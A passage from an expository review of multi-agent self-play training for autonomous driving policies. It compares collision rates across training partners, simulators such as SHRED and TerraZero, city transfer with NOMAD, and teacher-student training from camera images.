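Cautious traffic caused more at-fault collisions than aggressive traffic for every planner, and twice as many for SMART. The cautious cars drive slowly, brake often and wait at junctions where the recorded human went straight through. A car that expects the one ahead to keep moving will run into it when it slows or stops, and the rules then put the following car at fault. Tests that add only aggressive drivers would miss these collisions.

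More training didn't solve the problem. Distelzweig and colleagues trained for 100 billion steps, five times as many as spiced self-play used. The collision rate among IDM cars remained about ten times the rate among self-play cars and didn't steadily improve. A reward with a collision penalty six times as large and extra terms for comfort and lane-keeping produced an even larger gap.

The last row of the table shows a remedy that leaves the policy unchanged but limits when it drives. PDM-Closed controls the car until all 15 of its candidate paths score zero, for example because each would end in a collision. The self-play policy then proposes eight actions, and the planner simulates each one for a second and picks the best. Among IDM cars, this cut the policy's at-fault collision rate from 4.0% to 0.8%, while the share of scenes in which the car reached its goal fell slightly, from 80% to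 77%. Among replayed humans, the collision rate fell by almost half but was still 11.5%. The planner simulates other cars at constant speed, so it can't predict how they will react to the car it controls.

### Swapping fixed partners for copies

A smaller partner swap compares Cornelisse and colleagues' self-play policies with policies they trained against replayed humans, with one learning car in each scene. The table gives collision rates in percent. For the two self-play policies, the rates among copies count every collision, while the other rates count only at-fault collisions.

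| Trained with | Tested with copies | Tested with replayed humans |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed humans | 0.8–1.2 | 0.2–0.3 |
| Copies, no anchor | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Copies, 30-minute anchor | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The policies trained with replayed humans collided about four times as often once the other cars could react, possibly because a replayed car that slows down to give way always does. A policy can therefore learn to go as soon as it observes another car slowing. When two copies of that policy meet, each may slow down, respond to the other's slowing as if it were yielding, and then go.

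Cornelisse and colleagues consider the result consistent with the idea that a policy becomes more robust when its training partners react and keep learning. The experiment can't show which of those two properties matters, because replayed drivers do neither. Training with frozen copies of an earlier policy, which react but don't learn, would separate the two effects.

The reverse swap is no less harmful. Plain self-play's collision rate doubles when replayed humans replace copies of the policy, and the anchored policy's rate more than triples. Every policy in the table does worse away from its training partners, so training with evolving partners doesn't remove the dependence on familiar ones.

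In the right-hand column, policies trained against replayed humans have the lowest collision rate when tested among replayed humans, well below that of spiced self-play. A benchmark that used only this test would rank those policies first, even though part of their advantage may come from learning that the other cars never react.

### Varying the partners or the tasks

If a policy depends on its training partners, one remedy is to train it with many different ones. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, introduced a simple version called Fictitious Co-Play, which has two stages:

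1. Engineers train 32 policies by separate self-play runs. They save three snapshots of each: untrained, halfway to its final reward, and fully trained.
2. They freeze all 96 snapshots and train a new policy with partners drawn from this pool.

Partners from separate training runs follow different conventions, and snapshots from different points in training differ in skill. Because these partners are frozen, the new policy has to adapt to them.

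Strouse and colleagues tested Fictitious Co-Play in Overcooked, a two-player cooking game. With a partner cloned from human play, the agents delivered an average of 10.6 dishes per episode. When the untrained and half-trained snapshots were left out of training, the average fell to 4.7 with that partner and from 8.6 to 1.0 with one that acted at random. The agents therefore needed to practise with incompetent partners as well as with partners that followed different conventions. Also varying the partners' network designs brought no further gain. In a study with 114 people, Fictitious Co-Play agents scored higher than agents trained by self-play or with a cloned human model, and people preferred them as partners.

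In the merging game, such a pool would contain cars that follow opposite rules, as a league can. The new policy would also learn from half-trained partners that some drivers follow neither rule reliably.

Training with varied, frozen partners may work less well for driving than for Overcooked, because both players in Overcooked receive the same reward. If a frozen partner always yields, a driver's best response is to go every time, and the partner can never learn to push back. Training with varied partners can therefore also make a policy better at exploiting considerate drivers.

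Cross-environment cooperation, a method from 2025, varies the tasks instead. An agent trains with a single partner on an enormous number of randomly generated layouts, so habits that suit only one layout no longer work. These agents, too, worked better with people than agents trained by competing methods did.

Cornelisse and colleagues trained driving policies by plain self-play, so the training partners were always copies of the policy itself. When they increased the number of training scenes from 10 to 50,000, the collision rate among replayed humans fell from 25.2% to about 2%. But the at-fault collision rate among copies also fell, from 14% to 1% or less, so much of the gain probably came from better driving in new scenes rather than better coordination with strangers.

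### Pedestrians and cyclists that learn too

Road users also differ in how they can move and what they want. GIGAFLOW gives its simulated pedestrians and cyclists the same motion model as its cars. SHRED, which Chang and colleagues at the company Applied Intuition published in October 2026, trains all three together but gives each its own way of moving and its own reward:

| | Vehicles | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
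|---|---|---|---|
| What the policy controls | Changes in forward and sideways acceleration | Changes in speed and heading, or an immediate stop | Acceleration and steering |
| Number of actions | 12 | 50 | 49 |
| Distinctive parts of the reward | Double the collision penalty if the other party is a pedestrian | Penalties for walking on the road outside a crosswalk and for going too fast | Bonus for riding near the edge of the road |

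All road users share the networks that process the scene, but each type has its own memory, action head (the layers that choose the action) and value head (the critic). Chang and colleagues scale the rewards and advantages separately for each type, because the most common type, or the one with the largest rewards, could otherwise dominate the updates.

The simulator places road users at random and draws their destinations from the map. Each one observes its own size, handling and reward weights, but not those of others. Some are not given their destination and have to act sensibly without it. Training uses no human trajectories.

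On WOSAC's 2023 realism score, SHRED reached 0.631, compared with 0.619 for GIGAFLOW, which used a scripted policy for pedestrians in this test. A version of SHRED that treated all road users alike scored only 0.604. Chang and colleagues examined this drop further under the 2024 formula:

| Version | Overall | Vehicles | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SHRED | 0.721 | 0.742 | 0.724 | 0.672 |
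| Same motion model for all | 0.718 | 0.739 | 0.723 | 0.665 |
| Same reward for all | 0.714 | 0.733 | 0.711 | 0.663 |
| Same motion model and reward | 0.686 | 0.699 | 0.708 | 0.668 |

Either change alone lowers the score only slightly, while both together lower it by 0.035, with vehicles losing the most. The version with both changes also shares the memory and the heads across all types, so it differs from the full system in three ways. The result therefore does not establish that cars drive more realistically when they train among realistic pedestrians. The shared motion model is also the pedestrian one, which is an odd choice for a car. GIGAFLOW gave all road users a car's motion model and scored higher than the uniform version of SHRED under the 2023 formula.

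SHRED is still less realistic than imitation, scoring 0.721 against 0.752 for SMART with closed-loop fine-tuning. It scores slightly higher than SPACeR, at 0.717, but SPACeR scored 0.741 in its own paper, so this lead is weak evidence that SHRED is more realistic. SHRED's simulated futures for the same scene vary by an average of 5.4 metres, compared with 1.4 for SPACeR, which is useful for testing a planner in varied traffic.

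The planning results are better evidence that training with learned pedestrians and cyclists helps the car. Chang and colleagues trained a second policy with the same maps, vehicle motion and rewards, but with scripted pedestrians and no cyclists. They tested both on interPlan, which includes jaywalkers, blocked lanes and accident sites.

| Planner | 80 official scenes | All 335 scenes |
|---|---|---|
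| SHRED | 67.50 | 70.14 |
| SHRED trained with scripted pedestrians and no cyclists | 54.19 | 66.65 |
| SPDM, a rule-based planner with 60 candidate paths | 63.66 | not reported |
| Plain self-play policy of Distelzweig and colleagues | 42.1 | not reported |

Almost all of the benefit comes from the official scenes, where the hardest interactions are concentrated. If those 80 scenes are among the 335, the two versions of SHRED differ by only about 0.4 points on the other 255. The comparison can't separate the effect of learned pedestrians from that of learned cyclists, because the second policy trained without either. Even with scripted pedestrians, SHRED beat the plain self-play policy by 12 points, so other parts of the system matter about as much as the learned road users.

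SPDM's strong score shows that a planner can do well on interPlan by checking more candidate paths, without learning anything. Chang and colleagues caution that right-of-way conventions may not emerge in SHRED if they are missing from the reward, as happened at the stop lines in Tartu.

### Training a car with jaywalkers

A smaller experiment shows how easily a change of partners can be mistaken for better driving. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving Under Pedestrian Behavioral Uncertainty*, Aryan, Raghupathruni and colleagues (2026) used MAPPO to train one car with 12 pedestrians on a small synthetic map. The pedestrians follow scripted routes, but a learned policy decides when they go or wait. Each pedestrian has a hidden tendency to jaywalk, which is an input to the central critic during training but never to the car's policy.

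The trained car reached its goal in 78% of drives and collided in 14%. The best rule-based baseline reached its goal in 35% and collided in 33%, but it only steers towards the goal at full throttle, so beating it proves little. A better comparison is a car trained alone with scripted pedestrians, who never wait. That car collided in 20% of drives, and the paper's main figure of 30% fewer collisions comes from comparing this 20% with the 14% above.

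That figure reflects a change in both the car and the pedestrians. Aryan and colleagues also tested each car with each kind of pedestrian, running 500 drives per pairing. The table gives the percentage of drives that reached the goal, then the percentage that ended in a collision.

| | Scripted pedestrians | Learned pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Car trained alone | 65 / 20 | 65 / 16 |
| Car trained with pedestrians | 76 / 16 | 78 / 14 |

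When tested with the same scripted pedestrians, training the car and pedestrians together cuts collisions from 20% to 16%. Keeping the old car and replacing only the pedestrians cuts them by as much, because the learned pedestrians wait when a fast car approaches. Their reward includes a bonus for waiting, and real pedestrians may be less willing to wait. If the drives were independent, chance alone could also produce a gap of nearly five points in the collision rate. The increase in completed drives, from 65% to 76%, is more convincing.

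Jaywalking accounted for 13% of crossings but 62% of collisions, so a jaywalker's crossing was about 11 times as likely to end in a collision as one at a crosswalk. Within three metres of jaywalkers, the car averaged 8.1 metres per second, almost its top speed, compared with 5.4 near people on crosswalks. Yet when Aryan and colleagues removed jaywalking, the collision rate fell only from 16% to 15%. The car evidently also has trouble with pedestrians who use crosswalks, so hidden intentions can't be its main problem.

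### Races and drives with live people

The real-world evidence comes from drones. Geles and colleagues raced the policies from their league against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion, on a 75-metre course with seven gates. The policies had trained entirely in simulation, without a human pilot or a model of one.

In five one-on-one races, the policy finished every time, while Schaepper, the human pilot, completed 53% of the distance on average before crashing. In four races with three autonomous drones, the policies completed 92% and Schaepper 58%. He had finished all ten of his solo trials. Geles and colleagues suggest that he took more risks because he was behind. His drone made contact with an autonomous one only once.

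Training with varied artificial partners can evidently prepare a policy for a person it has never met, even on real hardware. But the drone-racing test involved one pilot and nine races, and the policies rarely had to respond to him because they were usually in front. They also received every drone's position and speed from a motion-capture system, which cars on public roads don't have. Racing has no equivalent of a stop line, so a policy can succeed without learning who should give way. It can also succeed if its rival crashes, whereas a driving policy fails if it scares another driver off the road, even if its own car is undamaged.

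In the driving user study by Sadigh and colleagues, people drove the other car, but the study tested a planner rather than a policy trained among other learners. Xiaomi's road tests involve real drivers, but the company has published no comparison with other policies. Cornelisse and colleagues describe replayed human trajectories and cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) as proxies, and leave open how far their results apply on real roads.

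A practical next step would be to replace one of the two people in Siebinga and colleagues' coupled merging simulator with a trained policy. But researchers would need roughly 1,100 encounters with each policy to have an 80% chance of telling a collision rate of 0.7% from one of 2.1%. That is slightly more than the 990 merges that Siebinga's nine pairs drove in total. Recording near misses, hard braking and who goes first would give useful answers sooner, because these happen far more often than crashes.

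## How trained policies cope with new roads, cities and cameras

A policy that copes with unfamiliar drivers can still fail on an unfamiliar road. The change may be as small as a new junction in a city where the policy was trained, or as large as a move to a country where people drive on the other side. Outside the simulator, the policy also no longer receives the exact positions of other cars and has to work from camera images.

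### New scenes from the same dataset

*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* tested the smallest of these changes. Its policy has only about 50,000 parameters and no memory. The policy was trained by self-play on 10,000 Waymo scenes for about a day on one GPU, then tested on 10,000 new ones. The table gives percentages averaged over scenes.

| | Reached goal | Collided | Left the road |
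|---|---|---|---|
| Training scenes | 99.84 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| New scenes | 99.81 | 0.44 | 0.31 |

The policy drove almost equally well in both, so it hadn't simply memorised its training scenes. But these figures include many cars that start next to their goals and only have to stay where they are. Of the remaining cars, 99.4% reach their goal, 0.5% collide and 0.6% leave the road.

Small failure rates per car also add up when a scene contains many cars. In 896 of the 10,000 new scenes, at least one car crashed, left the road or failed to arrive. The researchers estimate about one crash per 30 minutes of driving, in traffic without pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights. Many of the worst scenes had crowded junctions, fast highways or rare layouts such as roundabouts.

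Performance fell much further when the researchers changed the task. In 13 of the test scenes, they gave 27 cars new goals behind them, so the cars had to turn round. Fewer than 2% of the cars in the training data had to reverse or make a U-turn, and most of those that reversed were only leaving a parking space. The share of cars that reached their goals fell from 100% to 53.5%.

Another 15 minutes of training brought it back to 100%, so the policy can evidently learn a new manoeuvre quickly. However, the researchers trained and tested it on the same 13 scenes, so it may not be able to turn round in others.

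### How many scenes a policy needs

Cornelisse and colleagues varied the number of scenes used for self-play and tested the resulting policies in the 200 new scenes with the most interaction. The score is the share of drives in which the car reaches its goal without colliding or leaving the road. All other traffic replays human trajectories.

| Training scenes | Score without anchor | Score with 30-minute anchor |
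|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.312 | 0.425 |
| 100 | 0.598 | 0.722 |
| 1,000 | 0.868 | 0.897 |
| 10,000 | 0.891 | 0.926 |
| 50,000 | 0.908 | 0.931 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first 1,000 scenes. When scenes are scarce, adding more helps more than anchoring the policy to human data. Going from 100 to 1,000 scenes raises the unanchored policy's score by 0.27, while anchoring the 100-scene policy raises it by 0.12. When scenes are plentiful, anchoring helps more, and an anchored policy trained on 10,000 scenes scores higher than an unanchored one trained on 50,000.

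GIGAFLOW seems to contradict this, because it did well on maps of real roads after training on variants of only eight synthetic maps. But its maps are large, and every drive has a new start and destination. A Waymo scene covers a small area with fixed starting points and goals, so ten scenes provide only ten short driving tasks. The experiment therefore varies the range of traffic situations as well as the road layouts. Randomising the starts and goals on the same ten maps would show how much the layouts matter.

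### From Boston to Singapore

Singapore drives on the left and Boston on the right, and their roads are laid out differently. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* introduces a method called NOMAD for moving a policy between such cities without recordings of local drivers. It starts with a policy trained to imitate drivers in the first city and adapts it in four steps:

1. Engineers load a lane map of the new city, which gives the direction of travel in each lane and the lanes that it leads to.
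2. A program places cars in the lanes, facing the direction of travel, with speeds and traffic density typical of the city.
3. It gives each car a goal further along its lane or the lanes that follow.
4. The policy trains by self-play in these scenes, with a reward for reaching the goal and penalties for collisions and leaving the road. A forward KL penalty keeps it close to the original imitation policy.

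The researchers trained for a billion steps, which took 72 GPU hours, and tested in 800 recorded Singapore scenes. Realism is the WOSAC score.

| Policy | Reached goal | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of Boston drivers | 42% | 0.680 |
| Imitation of Singapore drivers | 55% | 0.701 |
| NOMAD, from Boston to Singapore | 87–94% | 0.757–0.770 |

The ranges cover the checkpoints with the best trade-offs between success and realism. The second policy had only eight hours of Singapore driving to imitate, so more data would probably have improved it.

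Most of NOMAD's gain comes from keeping cars on the road. The share of drives that failed after the car left the road fell from 36.0% to 0.9%, while the share that failed after a collision fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. Which side of the road cars drive on seems to have mattered more for transfer in the opposite direction, from Singapore to Boston. In one Boston scene, a car with the unadapted Singapore policy kept left and hit an oncoming car head-on. After NOMAD training, all the cars kept right and reached their goals.

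NOMAD needed the map of the new city to reach its success rate. When the researchers ran all the self-play in Boston, the policy still improved in Singapore, but its success rate levelled off well below NOMAD's. Adding recordings of Singapore drivers to the training improved on NOMAD only modestly. A policy trained by self-play in Singapore without any human data reached nearly every goal but drove less realistically, so the data from Boston drivers still helped keep the driving realistic.

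Every car in these tests ran the same policy, so they don't show how well it would coordinate with Singapore's own drivers.

### One policy for many places

TerraZero, a simulator and training system from Applied Intuition, is meant to produce policies that need no retraining in a new place. It uses real maps from Waymo and nuPlan and synthetic ones from CARLA, but no recorded driving. The simulator fills each map with randomly placed cars, roadworks, crashed vehicles and jaywalkers. It also varies the cars' sizes, handling and reward weights.

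In *TerraZero*, a policy trained only on nuPlan maps scored 0.733 for vehicle realism in Waymo scenes, compared with 0.740 for one trained on Waymo maps. The paper also reports that its policies could drive in left-hand traffic without explicit supervision, and attributes their robustness to randomisation rather than to any particular set of maps. Its transfer tests use about 100 scenes for each combination of training and test location, so they allow only a rough comparison.

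Differences in training and measurement may explain why this appears to conflict with the NOMAD experiment, in which self-play in Boston alone transferred poorly. The Boston policy had an anchor that kept to the right, and it trained in far less varied traffic. The researchers also used different measures, and a car can score well for realism over eight seconds without reaching a destination.

TerraZero's planner scores 94.19 on Val14, slightly above GIGAFLOW's 93.8, and 70.87 on the 80 official interPlan scenes, ahead of the rule-based SPDM at 63.66. However, both benchmarks use nuPlan roads, and the planner trained on nuPlan maps. The interPlan result is therefore evidence about unusual events, not unfamiliar cities, and the planner's training included the same kinds of roadworks, crashes and jaywalkers.

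*TerraZero* points out that SPDM needs different settings to do its best on each benchmark, while one TerraZero network leads on both. But that network's reward and vehicle inputs were also set separately for each benchmark, so it was tuned too. TerraZero's main weakness on interPlan is slow progress. On the larger set of 335 scenes, it scores 95.5 for avoiding at-fault collisions but only 67.1 for progress along the route.

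### What a map reveals about local rules

The left-hand driving is less surprising given how much information the map provides. In both systems, cars start in a lane, facing the correct way, with a goal ahead of them along the lane network. TerraZero also penalises driving against a lane's direction. Each policy therefore only has to learn to follow lane directions, without working out which side of the road people drive on. A policy that can do this on the right can plausibly do it on the left.

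Other local rules are harder to read from a map:

| Rule | What a lane map can supply | What it may leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Side of the road | Direction of each lane | Very little |
| Permitted turns | Which lanes connect | How early people change lanes |
| Speed | Posted limits | How fast people actually drive |
| Traffic lights | Which lanes each light controls | Whether drivers may turn on red |
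| Stop lines | Where the line is | Who goes first |
| Narrow stretches | Width and slope | Whether the uphill car has priority |

The last row is the merging game. Suppose a policy has learned that the uphill car goes first and is then used in a city where people follow the opposite rule. If neither driver reacts to the other, both go whenever the policy is uphill and both wait whenever it is downhill. The policy averages −5 per meeting, compared with 2 if it followed the local rule. Further self-play on the new city's map wouldn't necessarily help, because a population of copies scores the same under either rule.

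In the Tartu experiment, the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the stop-line scenes, even though the policy had trained on those streets. TerraZero makes cars stop at stop signs for a set time, but that rule doesn't determine who goes next. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* lists local driving culture and social conventions as hard to capture in a map. A small sample of local driving, such as the half hour used for spiced self-play, could teach a policy some of these conventions.

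### Teaching a policy to use camera images

Most of the policies described so far receive a list of positions and speeds, while a real car has to work these out from its sensors. Self-play from images is possible in principle, but at every step the simulator would have to render an image for every car and a large network would have to process it. Two systems from 2026 avoid most of this computation by first training a teacher on exact positions and then using it to train a student that drives from images.

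Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, built a simulator called Gigapixel that draws road users as plain boxes and lanes as flat strips. It produces about 50,000 driving steps a second on one GPU. Training has four steps:

1. A small teacher network learns by self-play from exact positions, much as in GIGAFLOW.
2. The student takes control of every vehicle in the simulator, using only the drawn images and basic information such as its own speed and route.
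3. At each training moment, the simulator copies the scene, and the teacher drives all the vehicles in the copy. The student learns to plan the paths that the teacher took.
4. Engineers pair real camera images with Gigapixel drawings of the same moments. They freeze the part of the student that plans and retrain only the part that processes images, until a photograph and its drawing lead to nearly the same internal features and the same plan.

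Steps 2 and 3 are a form of DAgger (dataset aggregation), in which the student drives and the teacher supplies the correct response. A student that only copied the teacher's drives would rarely practise recovering from mistakes, because a good teacher seldom drifts towards the kerb. With DAgger, the student drifts there itself and learns to get back. In a test with a small network, this method reached a driving score of 60 in roughly 3,000 times fewer steps than reinforcement learning from images.

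Rowe and colleagues also measured how much the other learning cars contribute. The table gives scores out of 100 on HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real streets from photographs and updates the camera view as the car moves.

| How the student trained in Gigapixel | HUGSIM score |
|---|---|
| Imitation without driving itself | 18.6 |
| DAgger, with the student driving one car | 30.1 |
| DAgger, with the student driving every vehicle | 33.2 |

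Most of the improvement comes from letting the student drive. Letting it drive all the vehicles adds another 3.1 points, but part of this gain may come from the extra training data, because every vehicle then supplies examples.

*TerraTransfer* skips the drawn images. It starts with a policy trained in TerraZero, which has one input network for roads and another for other road users. Engineers freeze the policy and replace these two networks with DINOv3, an existing image-recognition network, plus two small adapters. They then train the image side to minimise

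$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid o)\,\|\,\pi_S(\cdot \mid I)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{B^2}\sum_{i,j}\big(S_{ij} - \hat{S}_{ij}\big)^2$$

The first term trains the student, which receives image $I$, to match the action probabilities of the teacher, which receives exact positions $o$. In the second term, $\hat{S}_{ij}$ measures how similar the teacher's internal features are for scenes $i$ and $j$ in a batch of $B$, and $S_{ij}$ does the same for the student. The full method adds up this term for roads and road users. If the teacher's features for a stopped bus and a stopped lorry are nearly the same, the student's should be too, even though the vehicles look different.

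Both terms are necessary. The student scored 0.490 on HUGSIM with both, but 0.319 with only the first and 0.307 with only the second. The teacher trained for 96 hours on 16 GPUs, while the student trained for 10 hours on eight. Engineers could therefore reuse one teacher for several camera set-ups.

### Results with camera images

On HUGSIM, the best Gigapixel student scored 38.5, compared with 35.7 for the same network trained to imitate human drivers. Adding examples of recovering from mistakes to the imitation training raised its score to 38.1. On NAVSIM-v2, a benchmark with real camera images, the student scored 50.1 and ordinary imitation scored 48.3, but imitation with the extra examples scored highest, at 54.7.

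TerraTransfer's student scored 0.490 on HUGSIM, compared with 0.452 for the best earlier system. Its teacher, which had exact positions, scored only 0.520, so most of the remaining failures on this test seem to come from how the policy drives or from the scenes themselves rather than from errors in processing the images. The lead over the earlier system is less certain. The student scored 0.461 with 60% of the training images and 0.445 with 80%, so differences of this size can arise between training runs.

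The two systems' HUGSIM scores can't be compared directly, because *TerraTransfer* uses its own version of the scoring formula. LTF, an older imitation system, scores 23.7 out of 100 in the tests by Rowe and colleagues but 0.360 out of 1, or 36.0 out of 100, in *TerraTransfer*'s.

Both students did worse than the strongest imitation systems on HUGSIM's "extreme" scenes, in which other cars may try to hit the tested car. The self-play policies tend to give way and get stuck. The imitation policy that Rowe and colleagues tested often escaped by driving fast, but it crashed at an average of 5.3 metres per second, compared with 1.9 for the self-play student. A higher score in these scenes therefore doesn't necessarily mean safer driving.

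Neither student copies a human driver's path, but both still depend on recorded drives. Training requires real images matched to the positions of everything around the car, and someone has to collect and label them. TerraTransfer used 1.83 million such images from nuPlan, or about 51 hours of driving. HUGSIM's test scenes came from another dataset with different cameras and locations, so the student had to cope with some change in its input.

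The teachers also limit what the students learn. Boxes don't have brake lights or hand signals, so a teacher trained on them never learns to respond to either. A camera could pick up a brake light before the car ahead has visibly slowed, which would be useful in the merging game, but the student can't learn what the light means from the teacher. *TerraTransfer* proposes further training on real driving to fill this gap. The opposite problem arises when the teacher reacts to a cyclist hidden from the student's cameras, because the student then has to copy a response with no visible reason.

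### Evidence from public roads

HUGSIM and NAVSIM-v2 use real images but are still simulated tests. Evidence from companies is harder to assess. Xiaomi has published a video of its self-play policy on the road but no comparison with other policies.

*Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, an article on the website of the self-driving truck company PlusAI, describes how self-play helps train the company's SuperDrive system. Simulated drivers learn by interacting with one another, and engineers then make their traffic harder, for example by telling 60% of them to change lanes at the same time. SuperDrive learns from these encounters and from more than 7 million miles of expert human driving. A separate safety layer checks the planned paths for collisions before the truck follows one.

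The company says that SuperDrive's safety is "now moving beyond human capability". The article gives no crash rate, no distance driven autonomously and no comparison with a version trained without self-play. The 7 million miles are training data, not a record of the system's own driving. Because SuperDrive also learns from people and has a safety layer, even a good road record wouldn't show how much self-play had contributed.

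If human drivers have one police-reported crash in about 829,000 km, a fleet would need to drive roughly 2.5 million km without one to show with 95% confidence that its crash rate is lower. To measure how much self-play contributes, a company would have to test versions of its system trained with and without self-play on the same routes, with the same safety layer.
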